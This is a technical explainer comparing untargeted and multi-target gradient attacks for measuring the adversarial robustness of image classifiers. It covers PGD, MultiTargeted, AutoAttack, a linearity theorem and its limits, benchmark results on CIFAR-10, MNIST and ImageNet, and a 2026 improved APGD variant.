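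With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the attackable inputs. It always succeeded when both wrong classes could overtake the correct class, as expected, because pursuing either one would then lead to an error. When only one could overtake it, PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time. These figures imply that only one wrong class could overtake the correct class in about half of the attackable cases. MultiTargeted succeeded on every attackable input.

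The simulation also covered classifiers with more classes, where ordinary PGD had one restart for each wrong class. PGD again became less effective as fewer wrong classes could overtake the correct one. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers tend to have few such classes, so false peaks may matter most when the model under test is fairly robust. The simulation doesn't measure how many errors PGD misses on real image classifiers, which have trained weights and take thousands of input values.

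However, trained networks show a similar shape. When Mądry and colleagues examined the cross-entropy loss of digit and photograph classifiers, they found many local peaks spread widely across the allowed set. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and dipping in the middle.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Gowal and colleagues' theorem generalises the example to any number of classes and input values. Suppose the allowed set S is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and that on S every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Then C − 1 runs, one for each wrong class, find a point in S where the margin loss is as high as possible, so the attack finds an error if S contains one.

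The proof has three steps.

First, each run reaches the highest value of its own logit difference. Let p be any point in S where d_t is below its maximum, and let q be a point in S where d_t reaches it. The segment from p to q lies inside S because S is convex, and d_t rises at a constant rate along the segment because d_t is linear. Some points next to p therefore have a higher value, so p isn't a local peak and the search can't get stuck there.

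Second, the largest of these maxima is the maximum of the margin loss, by the earlier argument about perfect searches.

Third, the margin loss is positive at any error. If S contains an error, the maximum loss over S is also positive, and an attack that reaches this maximum has found a point where the classifier is wrong.

Gowal and colleagues note that the result also holds for models whose logit differences are strictly monotonic. For an ℓ∞ threat model, this means that as any one input value increases, each difference either always rises or always falls, though the direction can vary between input values. A difference may be nonlinear, but the signs in its gradient never change, so PGD moves toward the same corner of the ℓ∞ ball from every starting point.

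The linearity assumption must hold throughout the allowed set, not only close to the original image. The convexity assumption is easier to meet. Limits on the ℓ∞ or ℓ₂ size of a perturbation give convex sets, which stay convex when pixel values must also remain in the valid range. Letting the attacker change up to ten pixels anywhere in the image gives a non-convex set, because the midpoint of two allowed images can differ from the original in twenty pixels.

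The theorem also requires a search for every wrong class, or 999 searches per image on ImageNet. The guarantee no longer holds if the attack targets only the top-ranked classes.

Finally, each run must reach its maximum. Croce and Hein warn that PGD with a fixed step size may not converge even on convex problems. In the linear case with an ℓ∞ limit, this is not a serious difficulty, because the search has to cross at most the full width 2ε of the allowed set. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, it reaches the maximum in at most eight steps, but this is not guaranteed when the loss is curved.

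Gowal and colleagues prove that, for globally linear models, MultiTargeted is at least as strong as ordinary PGD. They describe the result this way in an appendix, but they state the theorem itself as showing that MultiTargeted is "stronger". MultiTargeted has no advantage if, for instance, every wrong class can overtake the correct one, because ordinary PGD on the margin loss then also succeeds every time.

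Their statement also covers PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but the input that MultiTargeted finds does not have to maximise cross-entropy. A linear example by Robey and colleagues shows how it can differ from the input that does. The example has two input values, x₁ and x₂, and the logits are −x₂ for the correct class and −x₁ and x₁ for the two wrong classes. The attacker may move the original input, (0, −1), by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

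Maximising cross-entropy moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still correct. A search towards the third class instead moves the input diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classifier is wrong. Changing x₁ raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. Cross-entropy depends on both logits, so it increases more when only x₂ changes.

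The cross-entropy loss has only one peak, at the correctly classified point. Restarts therefore don't help here unless a run passes through a misclassified point before it converges. The margin loss would find an error from almost any random start, because it considers only the highest-scoring wrong class.

### Where the argument stops

Robey and colleagues note that this theorem applies only to linear functions, while their own result about perfect searches holds for any classifier. But in a neural network, the search for each class can have its own false peaks.

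Gowal and colleagues try to extend the analysis to neural networks by considering the set of all logit vectors the network can produce from the allowed inputs. They write that the linear argument applies again if this set is convex. However, convexity is not enough, because the attack searches over inputs, not directly over logits. Consider a two-class model with one input value, where the correct class always has logit 0 and the wrong class's logit has two peaks, one higher than the other. The possible logit vectors form a straight segment, which is convex, but a search that starts near the lower peak will stop at that peak. This problem can't arise if the network is linear on the allowed set, as their formal theorem assumes.

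When the set of logit vectors is not convex, they say that either the margin loss or MultiTargeted may be better, and they construct examples of both. The classifier is linear, with two input values and three classes, but the set of allowed inputs is non-convex. In one example, the margin loss reaches the error from a larger range of starting points. Shifting the original input slightly gives MultiTargeted the larger range.

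The margin loss can do better because the wrong class it targets can change during a run. The invented example below keeps the allowed set convex, with x between −1 and 1, and makes the logits non-linear instead. The table gives the logits at four points, and each logit is linear between neighbouring points.

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| d₂ | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
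| Margin loss | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The errors lie to the right of x = 0.6, where class 2 overtakes the correct class. The margin loss rises all the way from left to right, so PGD finds an error from any starting point. The loss follows class 1 at first and switches to class 2 shortly before x = 0.

With small steps, a search for class 1 stops at x = 0 unless it starts at an error. A search for class 2 goes the wrong way if it starts left of −0.5. One random start for each class finds an error 80% of the time, while a single run on the margin loss always finds one.

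Neither attack is always stronger, so Gowal and colleagues also combine them. For ten classes, the combined attack alternates between the nine logit differences and the margin loss, which takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted alone.

Searching class by class also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on linearity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) observes that for some defences, a good targeted loss is easier to write than a good untargeted one, and recommends attacking each class in turn in those cases. With a poor loss, an attack can use up the allowed perturbation on changes that raise the loss without bringing the input closer to being misclassified.

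### How nearly linear are real models?

Gowal and colleagues expected MultiTargeted to do well on models that are close to linear within the allowed set, and they devised a test of how linear a model is there. They sampled a hundred random points in the allowed set around a test image, computed the gradient of a logit at each point and collected the gradients in a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which show how widely the gradients spread over different directions. If the logit is linear, all the gradients are identical and only one singular value is non-zero. They therefore took a faster drop from the largest singular value to the others as a sign of a more linear model.

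They averaged the results over all logits and ten test images. Three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models appeared more linear than the MNIST models they tested. Among three adversarially trained MNIST models, a small network appeared more linear than two larger ones of equal size, one of which came from the Mądry group.

The table shows the accuracy of the MNIST models under attack at ε = 0.3, with 1,000 steps per run. The first two attacks use the same total amount of computation, and the third uses nine times as much.

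| MNIST model | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry group | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With equal compute, MultiTargeted was a stronger attack than ordinary PGD on the small network but weaker on the two larger ones. Gowal and colleagues conclude that restarting a single loss is a better use of the runs on less linear models. On the larger networks, MultiTargeted roughly matched PGD when it had as many restarts for each class as PGD had in total.

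These results agree with the linear theory, but they cover only three models, and the small network is also much less robust than the others. Its size or lower robustness might explain the difference just as well as its linearity.

The test can also classify a non-linear model as linear. Gowal and colleagues write that a model is linear if only one singular value is non-zero, but that condition shows only that all the gradients lie along one line, where they may differ in length or point in opposite directions. For example, a logit equal to sin(w·x) has gradients that are all multiples of w, but the logit rises and falls repeatedly and can have many false peaks.

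Melamed and colleagues measured linearity more directly on robust models for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps and recorded how much the gradient changed relative to the original gradient. This measure also reflects changes in the gradient's length or sign. In random directions, the gradient changed very little. In the direction of the original gradient, which an attack would follow, small changes added up to a larger total.

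Melamed and colleagues also compared the logits on the way to an adversarial example with a linear approximation from the original image. The two were usually close, but the logits looked less linear for an image on which the standard AutoAttack ensemble had failed. They conjecture that this is because an adversarial example for this image is difficult to find. If other hard images show the same pattern, the linear theory describes easy images better than the images on which attacks disagree.

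## Measured differences between untargeted and multi-target attacks

On real image classifiers, a multi-target attack usually finds more errors than an untargeted one. The size of the difference depends on the model. In published comparisons, robust accuracy under the multi-target attack has ranged from 12.5 percentage points lower than under the untargeted attack to 1.4 points higher. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 and 2020, and in several the multi-target attack also used more computation.

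### What AutoAttack contains

The best-known multi-target search is part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. They meant it as a minimum test, with no settings to tune, for any new defence. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

| Attack | Method | Targets | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | APGD on the cross-entropy loss | None | 1 run of 100 steps |
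| APGD-T | APGD on the targeted DLR loss | Nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB-T | Search for the smallest change that causes an error | Nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | None | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.

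FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, treats the boundary between two classes as linear at each step. The untargeted version does this for all wrong classes at once, so its computation and memory grow with the number of classes. The targeted version needs only the boundary between the correct class and one target. Croce and Hein considered the untargeted version feasible for ten classes but prohibitive for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because researchers widely use it in that form and because it did best on randomised defences.

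On most models, APGD-T alone gives nearly the same robust accuracy as the full set of four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and on 19 of them, adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The largest drop was 4.26 points, on a model trained with bilateral adversarial training, where FAB-T was the strongest single attack.

APGD-CE is much less reliable than APGD-T. It left a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% robust accuracy, while APGD-T reduced it to 0%. The lack of a target explains very little of this difference, because untargeted APGD on the DLR loss cut the accuracy to 0.49%. To isolate the effect of targeting, a comparison has to keep the type of loss and the amount of computation the same.

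### Equal numbers of gradient steps

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD had 180 restarts and MultiTargeted had 20 for each of the nine wrong classes, with 1,000 steps per restart. On MNIST, both attacks had ten times as many restarts. The researchers tested an MNIST classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier from the Mądry group, and a second CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

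| Model | Steps per image | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry group | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry group | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

The last column counts an image as broken if ordinary PGD, MultiTargeted or the attack that alternates between their losses broke it. With 10,000 test images, 0.01 points is one image. On each CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted missed two of the images that at least one of the three attacks broke, while ordinary PGD missed 48 on one model and 65 on the other. On MNIST, ordinary PGD missed three and MultiTargeted missed 25.

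The comparison slightly favoured ordinary PGD, because Gowal and colleagues tried many combinations of optimiser, step size and loss for it and reported the strongest, but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. MultiTargeted's advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a little larger than the table shows, and the unequal tuning may explain some of its disadvantage on MNIST.

Untargeted and multi-target attacks differ by about half a point on CIFAR-10, but closing that gap by adding steps takes much more computation. On the Mądry group's model, a tuned version of ordinary PGD with 200 steps per image reduced accuracy to 45.18%. Using 900 times as many steps lowered this by 0.67 points, and switching to MultiTargeted lowered it by another 0.46 points with no extra computation. On the TRADES model, going from 1,000 to 180,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.35 points, and changing the objective lowered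 it by 0.63. Gowal and colleagues also found that MultiTargeted with a single restart was stronger on the Mądry group's model than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

### A larger difference with unequal budgets

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* tests a 106-layer CIFAR-10 network trained partly on unlabelled photographs. Its robust accuracy was 61.10% under untargeted PGD with the margin loss and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Untargeted PGD used 20 runs of 200 steps per image, or 4,000 steps. MultiTargeted used the same number of runs for each of the nine wrong classes, or 36,000 steps per image.

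The additional steps probably explain little of the difference. The researchers also tried untargeted PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, or 100,000 steps per image, and found it slightly weaker than 20 restarts of 200 steps.

The choice of untargeted loss matters more. When Croce and Hein attacked the same network with untargeted APGD, they measured a robust accuracy of 61.13% with the margin loss and 59.86% with cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy would have closed about a quarter of the original gap. Their targeted attack gave 56.27% with 900 steps per image, which is almost the same as MultiTargeted gave with 36,000.

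The researchers also plotted the loss around four images that MultiTargeted had broken and untargeted PGD had not. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but much of the allowed set sloped towards a point other than the error, similar to the false peaks in the linear examples. Restarts of untargeted PGD also ended at quite different losses on some of the images where the two attacks disagreed, but at nearly identical losses on randomly chosen images.

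A weak attack can also change which model looks most robust. The researchers trained networks of the same size with 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000 extra images and compared them with a TRADES model. They attacked the models with MultiTargeted and with FGSM-20, an untargeted attack that takes 20 signed gradient steps.

| Model | FGSM-20 | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 extra images | 59.41% | 52.64% |
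| 200,000 extra images | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 extra images | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Under FGSM-20, the model with 200,000 extra images appears 5.07 points more robust than the TRADES model, but under MultiTargeted its lead shrinks to 0.77 points. The model with 500,000 extra images leads TRADES by 0.93 points under FGSM-20 but trails it by 3.59 points under MultiTargeted. Targeting may not be the only cause of these changes, since MultiTargeted also took 1,800 times as many steps.

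### Thirty-six models outside MNIST

Croce and Hein made the broadest comparison, testing 45 models with the DLR loss for both attacks. The untargeted attack had five random restarts, and the targeted attack had one run for each of nine wrong classes. Each run took 100 steps, so the untargeted attack had up to 500 steps per image and the targeted attack had up to 900.

Nine of the models classify MNIST digits. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of the other 36, with a median difference of 2.5 points. The exception was the discontinuous classifier by Xiao and colleagues, for which robust accuracy was 1.07 points higher under the targeted attack.

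The difference exceeded five percentage points on only seven models. Five of these were trained with one of the four methods for which Ma and colleagues had found conflicting terms in the margin loss. The largest difference was on the sensible adversarial training model, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

Croce and Hein ran the cross-entropy attack both once and with five restarts, which gives a rough estimate of how much four more restarts would have helped the untargeted DLR attack. On 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, the extra restarts lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points. On the five models with conflicting terms, they lowered it by about two points. If restarts help the DLR loss to a similar extent, the unequal budgets account for only a small part of most differences and cannot explain a difference of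 12 points.

DLR is also not always the best untargeted loss. Choosing the strongest of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR for each of the 30 ℓ∞ models outside MNIST, with five restarts per loss, reduces the median difference from about 2.8 to 1.7 points. On the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, the difference falls from 1.75 to 0.28 points because untargeted cross-entropy was much stronger there than untargeted DLR. This comparison is generous to the untargeted attack, because it now gets 1,500 steps per image and the loss is chosen after the results are known.

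Even so, the targeted attack remains ahead on 28 of the 30 models. The differences on the five models with conflicting terms don't change, because DLR was already the strongest untargeted loss on them.

The untargeted attack is now stronger than the targeted one on only two models, the classifier by Xiao and colleagues and the Atzmon network, whose large logits had made cross-entropy ineffective. On the Atzmon network, the untargeted margin loss left about 40.0% robust accuracy, while targeted DLR left 41.16%. Among untargeted attacks on this network, the margin loss beat DLR by more than four points, so the result reflects the difference between the two losses more than the effect of targeting.

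### Why MNIST reverses the order

Croce and Hein's untargeted attack was stronger than the targeted attack on six of the nine MNIST models, by 0.09 to 1.41 points. The targeted attack was stronger on two, by 0.38 points each. On the remaining model, both attacks succeeded on every image.

Croce and Hein's cross-entropy results fit Gowal and colleagues' explanation that restarts matter more on less linear models. Going from one run to five lowered robust accuracy by a median of 1.1 points on the nine digit models and 0.3 points on the 25 CIFAR-10 models.

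Targeted APGD starts only once for each class, so if only one class is reachable and the search for it gets stuck at a local maximum, the attack can miss the adversarial example. An untargeted attack with five restarts has five chances to find a better starting point. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, MultiTargeted had 200 starts per class and was still weaker, but by only 0.22 points.

The size of the allowed perturbation may also affect the difference between the attacks. The usual MNIST limit is ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and a network can depart further from linearity within the larger set. Neither comparison separates this effect from the differences between the networks and datasets.

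Untargeted and multi-target gradient attacks both miss many adversarial examples on MNIST. Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of the nine models, between 0.6 and 5.6 points below APGD-T. On the Mądry group's digit classifier, it lowered robust accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries and no gradients. Ordinary PGD lowered it to 88.21% in Gowal and colleagues' test, but needed 1.8 million gradient steps per image. Croce and Hein therefore kept the targeted version of APGD in AutoAttack despite its weaker results on MNIST, and relied on Square Attack for that dataset.

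### Randomised defences

On a randomised defence, both the predicted label and the gradient vary from run to run. To account for this, Croce and Hein computed the gradient 20 times at the same point before each step and averaged the results. They then classified every attacked image five times and averaged the accuracy.

Cross-entropy outperformed DLR by 0.56 to 5.44 points on the six randomised models at ε = 8/255. Both attacks were untargeted, so the result supports choosing cross-entropy over DLR, but it doesn't show that untargeted attacks are better than multi-target ones on these defences.

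Croce and Hein's explanation is that cross-entropy pushes the image well past the decision boundary. FAB returns images on or very close to the boundary, so Croce and Hein left it out for three of the six models. On the other three, robust accuracy was 63% to 66% under FAB and 7% to 12% under cross-entropy.

These last three models, by Grathwohl and colleagues, are a weaker test of the explanation than they appear, because they are variants of one classifier and randomness has little influence on it. Croce and Hein therefore attacked the least random variant with five restarts, without averaging gradients, and reused the resulting images on the other two. Cross-entropy's lead over DLR was 4.2 to 5.4 points on these variants and 0.6 to 2.8 points on the other three models. If randomness were the main cause, the lead would probably be smaller on these variants, where randomness matters least.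 Some other property of the classifier may favour cross-entropy.

### A stronger untargeted attack in 2026

Later work has narrowed the difference by improving untargeted attacks. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented by Al-Najjar and Jelasity in April 2026, combines cross-entropy and DLR within one run of APGD, which computes an initial gradient before its main loop. Variant A uses cross-entropy for that gradient and untargeted DLR for the rest of the search. Variant B swaps the two losses.

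The change affects very little of the run, but the initial gradient could determine which region APGD searches, because its first step can cross the whole allowed set.

Variant A+ adds a few steps between the initial gradient and the ordinary DLR search. At each of these steps, it takes the class t that currently ranks tenth and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss:

−Targeted DLR = (z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

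Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from class t. On CIFAR-10, t is the lowest-ranked class, and the denominator may explain why the attack starts with it. While the correct class ranks first, the gradient of this expression lowers the logits of both t and the correct class and raises those of the third- and fourth-ranked classes. The extra steps would then give more wrong classes a chance to overtake the correct one before the DLR loss starts to favour the runner-up.

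The attack recomputes the tenth-ranked class for every image at every step. It tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class is unchanged from the previous step, and switches to ordinary untargeted DLR at the first large jump in that share. Later batches switch after the same number of steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not tune the choice of tenth place and suggest studying it further.

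The tests covered 12 robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Every run had 100 steps. The untargeted attacks ran once on each of the first eight networks in the table and, judging by the run times, five times on each of the last four, which came from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The threat model is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 unless the table gives ℓ₂. Times are in seconds on one graphics processor.

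| Model | Untargeted DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | APGD-T | Time, A+ | Time, APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 | 1,938 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 1,372 | 9,897 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 | 1,241 |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 1,107 | 6,343 |
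| SVHN | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 | 4,965 |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 | 3,294 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, smaller | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.65% | 83.63% | 288 | 2,339 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, larger | 85.20% | 84.96% | 84.89% | 84.85% | 1,413 | 11,383 |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 66.85% | 66.30% | 65.89% | 65.82% | 6,340 | 11,163 |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 80.88% | 80.61% | 80.56% | 80.53% | 6,788 | 12,884 |
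| RobustBench, CIFAR-100, larger | 45.10% | 44.89% | 44.67% | 44.51% | 5,225 | 8,991 |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-100, smaller | 33.42% | 32.43% | 32.24% | 32.09% | 749 | 1,272 |

Untargeted DLR was 0.23 to 2.19 points weaker than APGD-T. Variant A+ reduced the difference to between 0.01 and 0.70 points and took about as long as untargeted DLR, which needed 276 seconds on the first model. With one run, A+ was five to eight times faster than APGD-T. With five restarts on the RobustBench models, it took a little over half as long as APGD-T.

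Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested Variant B only on the first eight models. It was weaker than plain DLR on all of them but stronger than plain cross-entropy. Changing the loss for the initial gradient therefore helped whichever loss the main search used, but using DLR for the main search helped more.

The smallest differences in the table are probably noise. In theory, adding another attack to APGD-T cannot raise the measured robust accuracy, yet some of the combined results are up to 0.03 points higher than those for APGD-T alone. Separate runs of APGD-T must therefore vary by at least that much. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 points between A+ and APGD-T is effectively a tie, but the 0.70-point gap on SVHN is not.

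Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR with Variant A or A+ in AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's standard set of four attacks doesn't include untargeted DLR, which Croce and Hein used only for randomised defences. The replacement also makes little difference when APGD-T is run. Across the 12 models, using A+ instead of plain DLR lowered the combined robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points and raised it by 0.08 on one. A+ is more useful when APGD-T would take too long, such as when researchers need to test many versions of a model.

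Al-Najjar and Jelasity used APGD-T alone as their strong reference attack, without FAB or Square Attack. This shortens the evaluation and keeps the targeted part of AutoAttack that matters most on typical CIFAR-10 models. But the 12 models they tested had fairly small differences between untargeted DLR and APGD-T, and included neither MNIST classifiers nor any of the defences on which Croce and Hein had found differences of 6 to 12 points. A+ could therefore still be much weaker than APGD-T on an unusual defence.

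## Choosing which wrong classes to target

On CIFAR-10, an attack can target each of the nine wrong classes in turn. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes per image, and targeting them all would take too long, so researchers have to choose some. Many have used a single target. Their choice determines what the resulting accuracy measures. One ImageNet model appeared more robust than another under random targets, but not under a multi-target attack.

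### One target per image

There are three common ways to pick a single target, and two ways to summarise searches over all possible targets. C is the number of classes.

| Target | Searches per image | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class | 1 | How often can an attacker cause an error chosen without looking at the image? |
| Least likely class | 1 | Can the attacker force the label with the lowest logit? |
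| Runner-up | 1 | Can the attacker force the wrong label with the highest logit? |
| Easiest wrong class | C − 1 | Can the attacker cause any error at all? |
| Hardest wrong class | C − 1 | Can the attacker force whichever label they like? |

Carlini and Wagner take the attacker's point of view and call the easiest target the best case, a random target the average case and the hardest target the worst case. Only the easiest target corresponds to robust accuracy. The runner-up class is a guess at the easiest target, and the least likely class is a guess at the hardest. Both guesses take little compute because they need only the logits of the original image. Either can be wrong, because a class with a low logit may gain on the correct class faster than one with a high logit.

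Carlini and Wagner tested how much the choice of target matters by measuring the average ℓ₂ distance between an image and the adversarial example their attack found on undefended networks. An attack counted as successful only if the network assigned the target label, and theirs always succeeded.

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
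| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The ImageNet row is less exact. Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 random classes, but they label the two columns "untargeted" and "least likely".

The success of weaker attacks depends even more on the target. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value in a single step. On the CIFAR-10 network, it reached the easiest target on 99% of images, a random target on 51% and the hardest on 1%, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use a step of any size.

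A random target overstates robustness to arbitrary errors because most wrong classes may be out of reach on an image that is still vulnerable. If k of the C − 1 wrong classes are reachable, a random target is one of them with probability k/(C − 1). For an ImageNet image with five reachable classes, that is 0.5%. Among images that the classifier labels correctly, a perfect search for a random target would therefore report a robust accuracy of

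1 − (average of k) / (C − 1),

while the true figure is the share of images with k = 0. The first depends on how many classes are reachable and the second only on whether there are any. In practice the overestimate is smaller if any error counts.

### Which kind of attack is "stronger"

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, ran an experiment to settle a disagreement over whether targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner claim they are, whereas Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker". Lindqvist sided with Kurakin and colleagues, but the three papers compare different things.

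Carlini and Wagner's claim that untargeted attacks are less powerful than targeted ones is about what each attack can do. An attack that can produce any chosen label can also find the nearest error, by trying every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. An untargeted attack gives no control over which wrong label it produces.

Kurakin and colleagues describe a competition that Google Brain ran in 2017. Entrants submitted attacks on ImageNet-style photographs but could not inspect or query the 107 competing defences. An untargeted attack scored a point whenever a defence gave any wrong label, while a targeted attack scored only if the defence gave the label the organisers had assigned. The same team won both tracks, scoring 0.78 out of 1 with its untargeted attack and 0.40 with its targeted one.

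The scoring rule explains part of that difference. One team found that targeted examples built on a single model lowered the accuracy of other models but almost never made them output the target label. Another entrant, Sangxia Huang, tried to make his targeted attack more robust by randomly transforming the images during the search. The classifiers then usually gave a wrong label other than the target. All of these errors would have earned points under the untargeted rule.

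Lindqvist also writes that Kurakin and colleagues found even "worst-case" targeted attacks to be weaker. Lindqvist uses "worst case" to mean the hardest target class, whereas in the competition it meant the defence on which an attack had its lowest success rate. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, so each had at least one defence on which it never produced the assigned label.

Lindqvist's own experiment used small, undefended classifiers and one random target per image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.3% without an attack, 44.9% under targeted PGD and 10.9% under untargeted PGD. These results are good evidence that a single random target is a poor test of robustness to arbitrary errors, but they don't show how a search over all nine wrong classes would have compared.

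Some of the targeted results also look unreliable, probably because the targeted searches were not working properly. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ₂ attack left 84.0% accuracy with random targets and 8.5% without a target. An attack that always produced its target label would leave 0%, since the target is always wrong. Carlini and Wagner had reported a 100% success rate with random targets on their own undefended CIFAR-10 network. A version of the attack designed to produce more confident errors raised accuracy to 85.7%, higher than without an attack.

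Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) provide a cleaner comparison in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. They ran the same attack on six models, first counting any misclassification as a success and then only misclassification as a given target label, and recorded the median ℓ₂ distance to the adversarial examples it found.

| Model | Any error | Given target |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry group | 1.15 | 1.70 |
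| MNIST, provable defence | 1.62 | 2.31 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.07 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry group | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Requiring a particular label increased the distance by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 on the ten-class datasets, about 3 on one ImageNet model and almost 6 on the other. ImageNet models have hundreds of other classes, so the nearest one is likely to be much closer than a given target.

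The ℓ∞ results of Brendel and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they used a different ε for each setting. On the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, they report 57.0% accuracy under their untargeted attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, and 37.6% under their targeted attack, which could change it by up to 0.06. They chose each ε so that the best attack would fail on roughly half the images.

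Producing a particular wrong label is therefore harder than producing any error, and a single search for a random class is usually a weak way to find errors of any kind. Both results are consistent with the finding that searching for many wrong classes, and counting any error as a success, usually causes more images to be misclassified than an untargeted attack does.

### A lead that disappeared on ImageNet

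In 2018, Xie and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks built on the same 152-layer design, one standard and one with "denoising" blocks. They trained both on adversarial examples with random targets, at ε = 16/255, and found the denoising network more robust to random-target attacks.

Gowal and colleagues tested the same two networks on 1,000 images and counted any error as a success. They ran MultiTargeted with 20 restarts of 200 steps for each target class, and gave ordinary untargeted PGD the same total number of steps. The denoising network still appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two networks were about equal under MultiTargeted.

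Without an attack, the denoising network was 66.8% accurate and the standard network 64.1%. If both have the same accuracy under attack, the attack must have turned slightly more of the denoising network's correct predictions into errors.

Choosing target classes at random could make one network look more robust than another when they are equally robust. Suppose, hypothetically, that two networks classify every image correctly among 1,000 classes, and that 60% of the images are vulnerable on each network, so both have a true robust accuracy of 40%. Each vulnerable image has 100 reachable wrong classes on the first network and 20 on the second. A perfect search for one random wrong class per image would succeed on 6.0% of all images for the first network and 1.2% for the second, so their measured robust accuracies would be 94.0% and 98.8%.

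That doesn't explain why ordinary PGD, which has no fixed target, also favoured the denoising network. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the cause is the small number of reachable classes, as in their simulation with linear classifiers. Their explanation fits the ImageNet results, but they did not count the reachable classes for either network.

They also note that their results don't necessarily contradict those of Xie and colleagues. The denoising network may well be better at preventing an attacker from forcing a randomly chosen label, but it doesn't seem to be any better at preventing errors in general.

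### Targeting the classes with the highest logits

MultiTargeted needs less compute if it targets only the T wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Gowal and colleagues varied T on four CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models, again giving ordinary PGD the same number of steps. With T = 2, which gave each attack 8,000 steps per image, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet models and, by a clear margin, on three of the four CIFAR-10 models. On the fourth, the Mądry group's model, it needed more targets to pull ahead.

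Adding restarts improved ordinary PGD only a little. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that, on some images, very few starting points lead to an error. Targeting a second class may therefore be a better use of computation than running another 20 random starts towards whichever wrong class scores highest.

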